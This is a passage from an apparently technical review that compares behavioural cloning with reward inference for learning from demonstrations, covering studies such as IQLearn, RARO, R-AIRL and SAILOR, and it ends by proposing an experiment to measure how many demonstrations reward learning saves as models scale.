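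On familiar trial types, the AGENT network did about as well as a single human observer, who scored 91%, but its accuracy fell on unfamiliar ones. In one type of trial, the surprising agent passes through a wall. A network trained without such trials picked the right video only 5% of the time, compared with 100% for inverse planning.

The Baby Intuitions preference task comes close to testing how much a few demonstrations can reveal. An agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place, and then the objects swap positions. One of Gandhi and colleagues' cloners mostly predicted that the agent would return to the old place. In about 70% of trials, the other cloner and the video network predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The networks failed to combine two skills they had learned from separate training episodes. In 10,000 of these episodes,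 agents consistently chose one of two objects close to them, and in others they walked to a single distant object.

Tan and colleagues gave their planner priors over which object each agent prefers and how efficiently the agent moves, so eight scenes were enough to estimate both. But they also wrote the rules of the grid world by hand. The comparison is therefore between a correct, handwritten prior and one that networks had to learn from 28,000 narrow episodes. The derivation above doesn't guarantee success here, because it assumes that new experts come from the same distribution as the training data, and the benchmark deliberately breaks that assumption.

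A better architecture can help. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) combined a graph neural network with a transformer and reported new best results on three of the five tasks, with improvements of up to 48.9%. Improvements that large must be over earlier neural models, since inverse planning already scored at least 96% on every task. Unlike those models, the new network could link preferences to particular agents. Shu and colleagues suggested that pretraining on a wider variety of physical scenes might also help.

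### Goal recognition by large language models

Large language models have had far broader pretraining. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren et al., 2026) gave them part of an agent's plan and a list of possible goals, and asked which goal was most likely, without providing examples or fine-tuning. The problems came from four standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. For comparison, a symbolic method found each goal's "landmarks", the actions that every plan for that goal must include, and counted how many had already occurred. An answer was correct if the model ranked the true goal first or tied for first.

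| Share of the plan's actions shown | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B leads at 10% partly because it named more goals, an average of 4.9 from lists of about 14, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. Five goals picked at random would include the true one about a third of the time, so GPT-OSS-20B, at 67%, still did better than chance.

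A Bayesian observer should become more accurate as it sees more of the plan. GPT-OSS-20B did, but GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that it had a prior over plausible goals but little ability to update it. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, improved overall but had trouble with long plans. In a domain about dock-working robots, it identified the goal in only 54% of cases even after seeing the complete plan of about 52 actions, compared with 93% for the landmark-based method. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in combining many observations rather than in knowing the domain.

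So we can't assume that a large pretrained model has learned the Bayesian prediction, although some have learned a useful part of it. The models in this study answered questions about a written plan, and a model fine-tuned to act like the expert might do better or worse. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a hybrid method in which a language model proposes an agent's possible preferences and estimates how likely each action is under them. The method then uses inverse planning to update the probabilities of those preferences.

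### Pretraining on a theory of human choice

The clearest measurement of how a pretrained prior becomes less useful as data accumulate comes from psychology. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict how often people choose one gamble over another. They first trained it to reproduce the predictions of BEAST on roughly 100,000 problems, then fine-tuned it on human choices. BEAST is a theory that combines expected value with several known biases, such as a tendency to assume the worst outcome. This method is close to the recipe above, with BEAST in place of the reward prior and planner.

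For the main test they collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems, and used 80% of the problems for training. The table gives the mean squared error on the remaining problems. For some sizes the paper reports only the difference in error, so the table gives that instead.

| Training problems (approximate) | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
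| 420 (4%) | 0.020 | 0.0138 | 0.006 |
| 2,600 (25%) | – | – | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 (50%) | – | – | 0.0003 |
| 10,400 (100%) | 0.00947 | 0.00945 | 0.00002 |

With about 420 problems, the pretrained network was slightly more accurate than a random forest trained on all the data (0.0141). With 10,400 problems, pretraining made almost no difference to the final error, though it still shortened training. A prior should behave like this because its penalty per demonstration shrinks as 1/n.

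Fine-tuning also corrected errors in the theory. On a smaller public data set, BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, and the pretrained network reached 0.0053 after fine-tuning. An ordinary network given only the raw description of the gambles had an error of 0.0739, so neither the theory nor a flexible network did as well alone as the two combined.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about cloning. Bourgin and colleagues drew the 13,006 problems from the set they had used for pretraining, so the network had already learned BEAST's prediction for each test problem. Pretraining is unlikely to cover every test problem in most applications. Choosing a gamble also takes no planning over time, so the network didn't have to infer a goal from an action in one state and apply it in another.

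### Is there a reward inside a language model?

If pretraining on human text teaches a model what people are trying to achieve, we may be able to read a reward directly out of the model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained by next-token prediction contains a general-purpose reward model.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the dynamics simply append it. Next-token prediction is therefore behavioural cloning of whoever wrote the training text. Li and colleagues treat the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens as long-run values and run the planner's equation backwards, which gives

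r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where V(s) is the soft value calculated from the scores at s. This belongs to the family of equivalent rewards that Belomestny and colleagues derived for any policy. Even a network with random weights has such a reward, so its existence doesn't show that the model has learned what people want.

When the rewards are summed over a complete answer, the V terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt. The total reward is therefore β times the answer's log-probability, plus a constant for that prompt. This ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as the model's probabilities do, so a common misconception can rank above a correct answer that is rarely stated. The ranking also tends to favour short answers, because adding a token can only lower the log-probability. The paper's analysis avoids this problem by assuming that answers have equal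 lengths.

Reinforcement learning on this reward mostly makes the model's most probable answers even more probable. If the objective contains only this reward, the best policy always gives the answer that was most probable under the original model. The paper's experiments also penalised departures from the original model, with a coefficient of 0.01. If β = 1, the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 101. An answer that started out twice as likely as another would end up about 10³⁰ times as likely. Actual training presumably stops well short of this policy, but it moves the model towards it.

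Li and colleagues prove that the shortfall in return is at most proportional to Hε after reinforcement learning, compared with H²ε for the original model. Here H is the answer's length, and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context, including contexts that never appeared in training. If the expert uses some token 10% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, ε is at least 4.6. They conclude that the procedure corrects compounding errors, but both results are upper bounds, and Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic bound for cloning is often too pessimistic. The theorem also assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for a single true reward, which is hard to believe of text written by millions of people with different aims.

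The experiments are more encouraging than this analysis suggests. On RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers, the extracted reward averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. It was much better on chat (84.7% against at most 71.2%), but on the pairs classed as hard it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing. The reward came from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training after pretraining may already have taught it which answers people prefer, so the result doesn't show that next-token prediction on raw text is enough.

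Reinforcement learning on the extracted reward also raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In the paper's example, the original model started rambling and writing Python code, while the retrained one gave a short, clear solution. Greater decisiveness could explain such a gain without any knowledge of the goal. One could test this by lowering the original model's sampling temperature further, or by training on a different measure of its confidence. Li and colleagues call their results initial and warn that training a model on a reward extracted from itself may reinforce its biases. They also show that repeating the procedure gains nothing, since the new policy is already optimal for the reward.

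*Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes a similar argument about fine-tuned models, but subtracts a baseline from the reward, much as Watson and colleagues did for control tasks. Razin and colleagues found that log-probability rewards rely more on superficial cues in the wording, which is a reason for caution about both papers. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) instead trains a separate output layer to recover the reward behind a preference-tuned model. This training requires examples of toxic and non-toxic text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses reward inference for the fine-tuning itself.

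### Where pretraining would not help

None of these studies compared how many demonstrations a pretrained cloner and a reward learner need when their priors are equally good. But they suggest that a learned prior can come close to a built-in one on cases like those in its training data, as it did on AGENT's familiar trials. On other cases, a reward model and planner should still have an advantage.

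The simplest case is a goal that nobody in the pretraining data pursued. Suppose the corridor network has seen only experts heading for cells 1 to 6, and a new expert heads for cell 9. After the expert steps right at cells 5 and 6, the ideal prediction still gives "right" a probability of 0.88 at cell 2. But at cell 8 the network gives "right" a probability of only 0.10, because every goal it has seen lies to the left. Its average loss there is 2.08, against 0.69 for a cloner with no prior. If the network only takes demonstrations as input, more of them won't help, because under Bayes' theorem a goal with zero prior probability stays at zero. Fine-tuning can eventually correct the mistake, but it starts from a confident wrong prediction.

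Pretraining can also provide almost no prior for a familiar goal if the goal is described in unfamiliar terms. Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' planning performance collapsed after researchers disguised the names of objects and domains. Pretraining may therefore supply less of a prior than a company expects if the process it wants to automate has its own jargon.

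Changes in the dynamics, such as swapping the corridor's two buttons, cause a similar problem for a pretrained cloner. It needs to have been trained on corridors with different controls and be able to infer which kind of corridor it is in.

An engineer can fill gaps like these in a reward prior by hand, for example by adding cells 7 to 9 to the list of goals, even if no one has ever walked there. To fill the same gaps in a cloner's prior, the engineer needs demonstrations of the missing goals being pursued. If people can't provide them, the engineer has to simulate experts, which again requires a reward for each goal and a planner that works in the new environment.

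## What do comparisons with large models show?

A behavioural cloner and a reward learner can start from the same pretrained language model and train on the same demonstrations, so neither has an advantage from pretraining. In most published comparisons of this kind, the reward learner scores higher. But few of these studies vary the number of demonstrations. In the studies with the largest gains, the reward learner also trains on answers it generates, which plain cloning doesn't do.

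### Where a gain could come from in text generation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem with known dynamics but no given reward. Trial runs therefore need no simulator, although they still take a lot of computation.

Since the dynamics are also deterministic, likelihood fitting and min-max reward inference over matching classes are equivalent even on finite data. If a reward learner beats a clone here, there must be another cause. The reward class may rule out some of the clone's possible policies, the reward learner may train on text it generated, or one of the two may not have fully optimised its training objective.

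Sun and van der Schaar instead appeal to the quadratic bound on compounding error, as does *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). But Foster and colleagues showed that this bound is often too pessimistic. The 2026 paper also describes a way to learn a policy and a reward together. It notes that its finite-sample objective approaches the exact reward-inference problem as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, but this doesn't establish how many demonstrations are enough.

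### The 2024 comparison on T5 and PaLM 2

Wulfmeier and colleagues ran the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of a reward. They fine-tuned T5 models and a small PaLM 2 model, with sizes ranging from 250 million to 3 billion parameters, using likelihood training, GAIL and a method called IQLearn. They rewrote IQLearn's loss for each token as

−log π(a | s) + λ [v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′)]²

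where v(s) is a learned value for the text so far. The left-hand term is the cloning loss, and the right-hand term penalises large implied rewards, much as Reddy and colleagues' penalty did. With λ = 0, the method is plain cloning.

This version of IQLearn trains only on the demonstrations, so both methods used the same data and pretrained network, and neither trained on text generated by its own model. Any gain must come from the penalty or its effect on optimisation.

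The T5 models learned to solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and to summarise news articles in one sentence (XSUM). Wulfmeier and colleagues call the gains in task performance small but notable, and clearest in mathematics. On XSUM, nearly all runs across two model sizes and every training method scored within about three points of each other on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

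IQLearn improved diversity more clearly. Its answers to a given prompt resembled each other less than the clone's did. Rewarding randomness at each token during training can also make a clone's answers more varied, but in these experiments it lowered task performance. Larger T5 models scored higher and repeated themselves more. The paper doesn't report a trend in the gap between the methods as models grow.

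The researchers varied the number of demonstrations only for the smallest T5 model. On GSM8K they used between about 1,000 and 7,000 training problems, and IQLearn outperformed behavioural cloning throughout that range. On small subsets of XSUM, the clone overfitted and its score fell as training continued, while IQLearn's did not. Stopping the clone's training earlier would presumably have avoided part of that drop. They also found larger gains from IQLearn on smaller data sets and on data sets with longer answers, as one would expect if a reward helps most when demonstrations are scarce and tasks are long.

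The number of demonstrations a method saves depends on both its lead in accuracy and how much accuracy improves with more data. Suppose a reward learner is always one percentage point ahead of behavioural cloning. If each doubling of the data adds two points, behavioural cloning needs about 1.4 times as many demonstrations to catch up. If each doubling adds only half a point, it needs four times as many. The paper reports the gap in accuracy but doesn't convert it into a saving in demonstrations.

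Wulfmeier and colleagues tested PaLM 2 on GSM8K, summarising online posts, and English-to-German translation with 285 million examples. IQLearn did better than cloning on all three, mainly when the model sampled at low temperatures. At some lower levels of accuracy, cloning gave an equal or better trade-off. The translation result shows that an advantage can persist with a very large data set, but the cloned model overfitted there too, so they had to stop training early.

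The penalty added fairly little time to each update compared with cloning: 4% on the smallest T5 model, 44% on the middle one and 31% on the largest. Training the model on its own generated text would have made each update take roughly three to five times as long as a cloning update. In a test on the smallest model, training on generated text improved diversity but hardly changed accuracy.

They explain this with a toy problem in which an agent moves along a row and slips 10% of the time. The demonstrations contain no slips. Practice raised the agent's success rate by over 11% if it could get back to the row after a slip, but made much less difference if it couldn't. A language model that has written a wrong token is like the agent that can't get back, because it can't delete the token.

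These results are now mainly of historical interest. None of the T5 models solved much more than 30% of the GSM8K problems, even with a calculator. In a later study, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 90%. Newer models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can notice a mistake and try again. The argument from the toy problem may therefore not apply to them.

### Learning to reason from finished answers

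Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained models to reason using only questions and expert answers, without the expert's working. Cloning has trouble with such data. A model might reach the expert's answer a by any of countless chains of reasoning z, so the probability to maximise is

π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q)

summed over all chains for question q, and nobody can compute that sum. Cai and colleagues instead learn a reward r(a, q) for answers. If the model maximises this reward minus a penalty of strength β for leaving its reference policy, the best policy is

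π(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) exp(r(a, q) / β) / Z(q)

Training still maximises the likelihood of the expert's answers under this policy. It raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the model's own, using reinforcement learning in place of the sum that is impossible to compute.

The RARO method uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and answers. The critic compares that answer with the expert's and either labels one of them as the expert's or outputs a tie. The policy gets a reward when the critic picks the wrong answer, and a smaller reward for a tie.

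One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations for about 131,000 problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO solved 54.4% of the test problems, compared with 40.7% for behavioural cloning and 57.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. In one published example, the RARO model was given 19, 11, 48 and 6, and tried 19 expressions before it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)).

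The clone learned to answer straight away, however, while RARO let the model think first. The results depend heavily on how long it could think:

| Tokens allowed | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| RARO | 33.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% | 54.4% | 61.3% |

RARO was behind with 256 tokens and level with 512, so most of its advantage at 2,048 tokens seems to come from having room to search. This is almost the opposite of the saving in the nine-cell corridor, where a reward helped by ruling out most policies. In RARO, the reward helps by making it possible to train a larger class of policies, including those that reason before answering.

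The second task used about 103,000 mathematics problems from the DeepMath data set. The table adds another method that trains a model to reason without a checker. This method rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable, so it doesn't need a critic.

| Model size | Before training | Clone | Probability of expert's answer as reward | RARO | With automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
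| 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO's lead over cloning grew from 5.6 to 15.2 points as the model grew, partly because cloning stopped helping. The two larger models scored slightly lower after cloning than before, presumably because training them to answer immediately did not improve their reasoning. DeepMath includes worked solutions, but Cai and colleagues withheld them from every method because RARO can't use them. Cloning trained on those solutions would be a stronger baseline.

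The method that rewards the probability of the expert's answer is a fairer comparison, because it also has the model reason. RARO's lead over this method grew from 3.6 to 8.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain the growth. On Countdown, the method reached only 2.2%, hardly better than no training, so a learned critic can clearly improve results beyond what letting the model reason achieves.

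The critic is the same network as the policy, so its advantage probably doesn't come from a small reward class. However, the critic is given the expert's answer. In DeepMath, the demonstration is just the correct final answer, which the automatic checker also uses. RARO therefore has much the same information as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it has to learn what counts as a match.

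The gain also depends on how the critic is trained and used. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.3% to 35.4% when the critic had no store of old answers to train on, and to 35.9% when the critic judged without reasoning first. Both scores are about the same as the clone's.

Poetry is a better test of tasks that can't be checked automatically. RARO learned from about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged the results. With 7 billion parameters, RARO's poems beat the originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for behavioural cloning. With 1.5 billion, the figures were 7.8% and 2.3%. But training was less stable, and rewards fluctuated. Some of the difference could also come from GPT-5 favouring a certain style of poem.

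Larger models were not always more accurate. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy dropped from 54.4% to 49.7% when the model grew from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when training used the automatic checker, so the cause is probably the reinforcement learning that both methods share.

None of these experiments varies the number of demonstrations. Cai and colleagues discuss "sample efficiency", but they measure it in training iterations. By that measure, RARO is less efficient than reinforcement learning with a checker, because the critic has to learn its task first.

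### Rewards for steps of reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score reasoning and then trains the model to produce reasoning that scores highly. A critic trained only to tell expert text from model text could rely on style, so R-AIRL also counts the model's own solutions as good examples if they reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are model solutions with a different answer and copies of expert solutions with errors added.

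Scoring only the end of the solution was more reliable than scoring every token or every fifteenth token. The table compares that version of R-AIRL with a clone on GSM8K, on broad scientific questions (MMLU-Pro) and on medical questions (MedReason). Each cell gives the clone's accuracy followed by R-AIRL's.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1%, 85.8% | 48.1%, 48.5% | 65.4%, 67.1% |
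| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6%, 80.6% | 47.2%, 43.3% | 79.5%, 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6%, 90.4% | 53.9%, 55.6% | 67.4%, 68.9% |

R-AIRL scores higher in seven of the nine comparisons. On GSM8K it leads by 14 to 16 points. On the other two data sets, the differences range from −3.9 to +1.7 points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points, so these results show little overall advantage. People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, and language models wrote the others. Modern models may already write better solutions to school mathematics than the human ones, in which case copying the human solutions would hold the models back. The main comparison doesn't include the models' scores before training, which would help to test this.

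More detailed rewards were riskier. When the critic scored every token, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 38.4% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than the clone did. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward. The critic has many more chances to be wrong when it scores every step than when it scores the whole solution once.

Unlike a clone, the learned reward can be used to choose the best of 16 solutions written by a model. This improved accuracy over a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. It also worked on solutions written by a clone, in all 18 combinations of learned reward and task tested, with gains of up to 13 points. The largest gain overall was 17.4 points, for the Qwen model trained on token-level rewards, but that raised its accuracy only to 55.7%, below the clone's 70.1% from a single attempt. Taking the most common answer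 among the 16 also worked well and needs no reward, although weighting the votes by reward did best overall.

Other recent papers build on the same idea. *rePIRL* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn rewards for steps of reasoning, and warns that rewarding a model's own confidence instead often damages the model late in training. *Beyond Imitation* reports that training a clone further on a reward taken from the clone itself consistently improved it on instruction-following tests. These gains come from making better use of a fixed set of demonstrations, so we can't infer from them how small the set could be.

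### Routes, virtual rooms and robots

Reward inference has operated at its largest scale in route planning. In 2024 Barnes and colleagues, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred a reward from drivers' trips on a road network with hundreds of millions of states. To make planning feasible, they compressed the network, divided the world into regions, and planned carefully for only a limited number of steps before switching to a planner that needs less computation. The learned reward improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide, but this is relative to an existing routing baseline, so it doesn't show an advantage over cloning.

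*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind, 2020) compared agents trained only by behavioural cloning with agents that combined cloning with a GAIL-style learned reward and some additional training objectives. Both kinds of agent learned from the same recordings of people playing language games in a virtual room, where one person gave instructions and the other carried them out. Human judges rated the behaviour of the combined agents as better, but only these agents also practised in the virtual room.

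The strongest evidence that reward inference can need fewer demonstrations comes from robotics. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), Jain and colleagues learned a reward model and a model of the environment, and used them to correct a cloned policy's plans as it acted. They tested this method, SAILOR, on a dozen simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects it sees through cameras. SAILOR did better than a diffusion policy cloned from the same data, and still did better when the diffusion policy was given five to ten times as many demonstrations.

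SAILOR needed trial runs to make this saving, and the clone had none. In a simulator, trial runs use only computation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that on a real robot each attempt takes time, energy and equipment, often needs a person to reset the scene, and can break something. If a demonstration takes a minute to record and a failed attempt takes a minute to clear up, saving 500 demonstrations is not worth 10,000 attempts.

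### What each comparison held equal

The table lists the studies that compared a reward learner with a behavioural clone. "Practice" means acting or writing during training and learning from the result.

| Study | The same for both methods | Different | Number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, IQLearn without practice | Demonstrations, pretraining, no practice | Compute, by 4–44% per update | Varied for both methods, on the smallest T5 model |
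| Cai and colleagues | Demonstrations, pretraining | Practice, compute, reasoning before answering | Fixed |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Demonstrations, pretraining | Practice, compute, sorting of attempts by final answer | Fixed in the main comparison |
| *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* | Demonstrations | Practice, compute | Fixed in the main comparison |
| SAILOR | Demonstrations in the main comparison, starting policy | Practice, compute, planning while acting | Increased for the clone, by 5–10 times |

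Only the IQLearn and SAILOR comparisons give direct evidence of how many demonstrations a reward saves. The main results of the other three show higher final scores from the same data. IQLearn's comparison isolates the reward's effect better than SAILOR's, and its gains were small. SAILOR's gain was large, but we can't tell how much of it came from the reward and how much from the practice.

Letting the clone practise too could separate the effect of practice from that of the learned reward. In the Countdown experiment, for example, a clone could write many solutions, keep those that end in the expert's answer and train on them. This would use the same demonstrations and a similar amount of computation, but a simple matching rule would replace the learned reward. It wouldn't work for poetry, because two good poems on the same subject may have no lines in common.

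### How far cloning scales by itself

Pretrained language models show that cloning also improves with larger models and more data. In 2023, Tuyls and colleagues found a similar pattern in Atari games and in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, which they reported in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*. As they used more computation to train larger models on more data, the cloning loss fell smoothly, and the average score rose as the loss fell. They used these trends to choose the size of new NetHack agents, which scored about 1.5 times the previous best.

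In these games, at least, compounding error did not stop the loss from being a good guide to how well the clone played.

Trends of this kind would also show whether the saving from reward inference grows with scale. Suppose a clone's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A reward learner with half the clone's error at every n would always need a quarter as many demonstrations to reach the same error. For this proportional saving to grow, the reward learner's error would have to fall faster than the clone's as n increased. Tuyls and colleagues measured only cloning, so their results provide one of the two trends needed for this comparison.

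In 2024, Lin and colleagues measured the same curve for real robots in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 tests. Performance in new environments and with new objects roughly followed a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Policies cloned from data that four people collected in one afternoon succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new environments.

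Reducing the number of demonstrations may therefore help less than it seems, because demonstrations are not interchangeable. Suppose a team records 50 demonstrations in each of 30 kitchens, and a reward model would reduce that to 20 in each. The team would record 900 fewer demonstrations but still have to visit all 30 kitchens, which may be most of the work. A reward model that needed demonstrations from only ten kitchens would be far more useful. That seems possible in principle, because "the cup is on the shelf" describes success in any kitchen. But the reward model also has to recognise cups and shelves it has never seen, and it may need demonstrations from the other 20 kitchens to learn to do so.

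## What experiment would settle the question?

Published comparisons rarely vary the number of demonstrations and the size of the models together, so they can't show whether reward inference saves less as models grow. *IMLE Policy* (2025) notes that dataset size is often overlooked even in research on cloning alone. A better experiment would measure the *saving*, which is the number of demonstrations a clone needs to reach some level of performance divided by the number a reward learner needs to reach it. If the clone needs 400 and the reward learner 100, the saving is 4.

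### Rival predictions

If reward inference helps only small models, the ratio of the data cloning needs to the data reward inference needs should fall towards 1 as models grow. Large policies may learn good priors from pretraining, and large reward models may lose the restrictions that let small ones learn from less data. If the structure of rewards keeps helping, the ratio should level off above 1. It may also be larger on long tasks, where one inferred goal determines many actions.

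Suppose behavioural cloning needs 8 times as much data as reward inference with networks of 1 million parameters, 4 times as much with 10 million and twice as much with 100 million. If the ratio keeps halving, the two methods will need the same amount of data at 1 billion. Ratios of 8, 6 and 5.5 would instead suggest that the saving levels off at a little above 5. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as "no saving", for example a 95% confidence interval for the ratio that lies entirely below 1.25 at the largest size. An interval entirely above 2 could count as a lasting saving, and any other result as undecided.

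### Task and design

The experiment needs a task in which the experimenters know the expert's true reward, can plan for it exactly, and can change the dynamics. Delivery driving in computer-generated towns would meet these requirements. Each simulated expert gets its own reward, drawn from a known prior over weights for travel time, tolls, hills and noise, and follows the soft-optimal policy for that reward.

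The task should be hard for a small model trained on little data, and a large model trained on plenty of data should still have room to improve. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, call this a low floor and a high ceiling. They asked a similar question about equivariance, another kind of built-in structure, and their study is a useful template.

| What varies | Values |
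|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4, 8, 16 and so on, up to 1,024 |
| Policy network | 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion parameters |
| Reward network | The same four sizes |
| Length of a delivery | 20 or 200 steps |
| Planner | Exact, or learned from trial runs |
| Starting point | Untrained, or pretrained on other drivers' recordings |
| Test | New deliveries in the same town, before and after its dynamics change |

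Cloning needs 9 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144 settings. Reward inference with an exact planner needs no policy network, so it also has 144. With a learned planner, the policy and reward networks could be matched at each of the four sizes, and the largest policy could also be paired with the three smaller reward networks. These seven combinations give 9 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 252 settings. With five training seeds each, the 540 settings require 2,700 runs before any controls.

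Comparing exact and learned planners matters because a poor planner can make reward inference perform worse than cloning, even if the reward model is good. For the changed-dynamics test, the experimenters close some roads and swap the controls at some junctions. Every learner, including the clone, takes the map and controls as input and receives the updated versions for this test.

The tests of SAILOR, the robotics method that beat clones trained on five to ten times as many demonstrations, come closest to this design. Jain and colleagues compared the methods at three dataset scales and found that the clones' performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. They also tested a reward learner that practised without a model of the environment. It still trailed SAILOR with five times as many trial runs, so a learned reward and practice can't fully explain SAILOR's lead. But the main experiments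 did not vary policy size, so we don't know whether a larger clone would level off at the same point.

### Giving the clone the same resources

The clone should get as many trial runs and as much compute as the reward learner. Sun and van der Schaar point out that access to a dynamics model is essential for controlling the error bound in imitation learning, so a clone without this access has a disadvantage unrelated to rewards. In *FM-IRL* (2025), only the reward learner practised online, and it beat the cloned policies on all but one task. The paper attributes the gap to the clones' lack of exploration, which may be right, but a clone could explore too.

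A clone can practise without inferring what the expert wants. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) trained five clones on different resamples of the same demonstrations. Another clone then practised on a simulated racetrack for about 3 million steps. It received a reward of +1 where the five clones roughly agreed and −1 where they disagreed strongly, which encouraged it to stay in familiar situations.

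With one demonstration, the best practising clone scored 61% or 112% higher than the best ordinary clone, depending on which of two experts supplied the data. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 6% higher or 7% lower. Without this control, a researcher might attribute a similar pattern to reward inference.

The gains are uncertain because Petrazzini and Antonelo trained once in each setting and used the true task score to choose when to stop. At the end of training, the practising clones scored below the best ordinary clone in three of the four comparisons.

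Giving each method the same number of trial runs may still not make a comparison fair. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) tested a variant of its reward learner that trained its reward, value and policy networks only on fresh experience. With the same number of interactions, this variant was less efficient and less stable than the full method, which reused old experience. The practising clone should therefore be able to reuse its old experience too.

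Compute is harder to match. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same calculated number of operations could differ by as much as tenfold in training time, so the experimenters should report both the operation count and the training time.

The experiment should also compare the reward learner with clones that use good generic regularisers. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) improved on standard cloning by 15–46% with the same demonstrations and no practice. For each new state, its policy looks up similar states in the demonstrations, predicts an action from each and averages the predictions. This smooths out erratic behaviour between recorded states. *CLASS* (2025) added a pretraining step that teaches a robot's network which situations call for similar sequences of actions. Combined with retrieval, it beat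 cloning from scratch at every dataset size from 20 to 1,000 demonstrations.

These gains are as large as some that researchers have attributed to learning rewards. A fair experiment would therefore include cloning baselines that use weight decay, retrieval and averaging over many clones, and the reward learner would have to beat the best of them.

### Simulated demonstrations

The decisive control is a behavioural clone with the same prior as the reward learner. To build it, the experimenters pretrain a policy on simulated experts, generated with the reward learner's reward prior and planner, then train it further to imitate the target expert's demonstrations.

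If the resulting clone needs no more demonstrations from the target expert than the reward learner does, the reduction in data came from the prior, and planning at test time was unnecessary.

If the clone does need more data, this could be because the network never learned the prior. The experimenters can check this in towns small enough to calculate exact Bayesian predictions, by comparing those with the network's predictions for new simulated experts. They should also test a version that takes the target's demonstrations as input instead of being fine-tuned on them, since fine-tuning can change the weights in ways the reward prior would not favour.

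Pretraining could also help simply by familiarising the network with maps. A control policy, pretrained on equally many demonstrations from experts with an arbitrary habit at each junction, would test for this. If the control does just as well, goals contributed little to the gain.

The changed-dynamics test could include two policies, one trained on simulated experts in the original towns only, and the other also trained on simulated experts in towns with closed roads and swapped controls. If only the second policy performs as well as the reward learner, simulated data can replace planning, but only for changes that someone anticipated.

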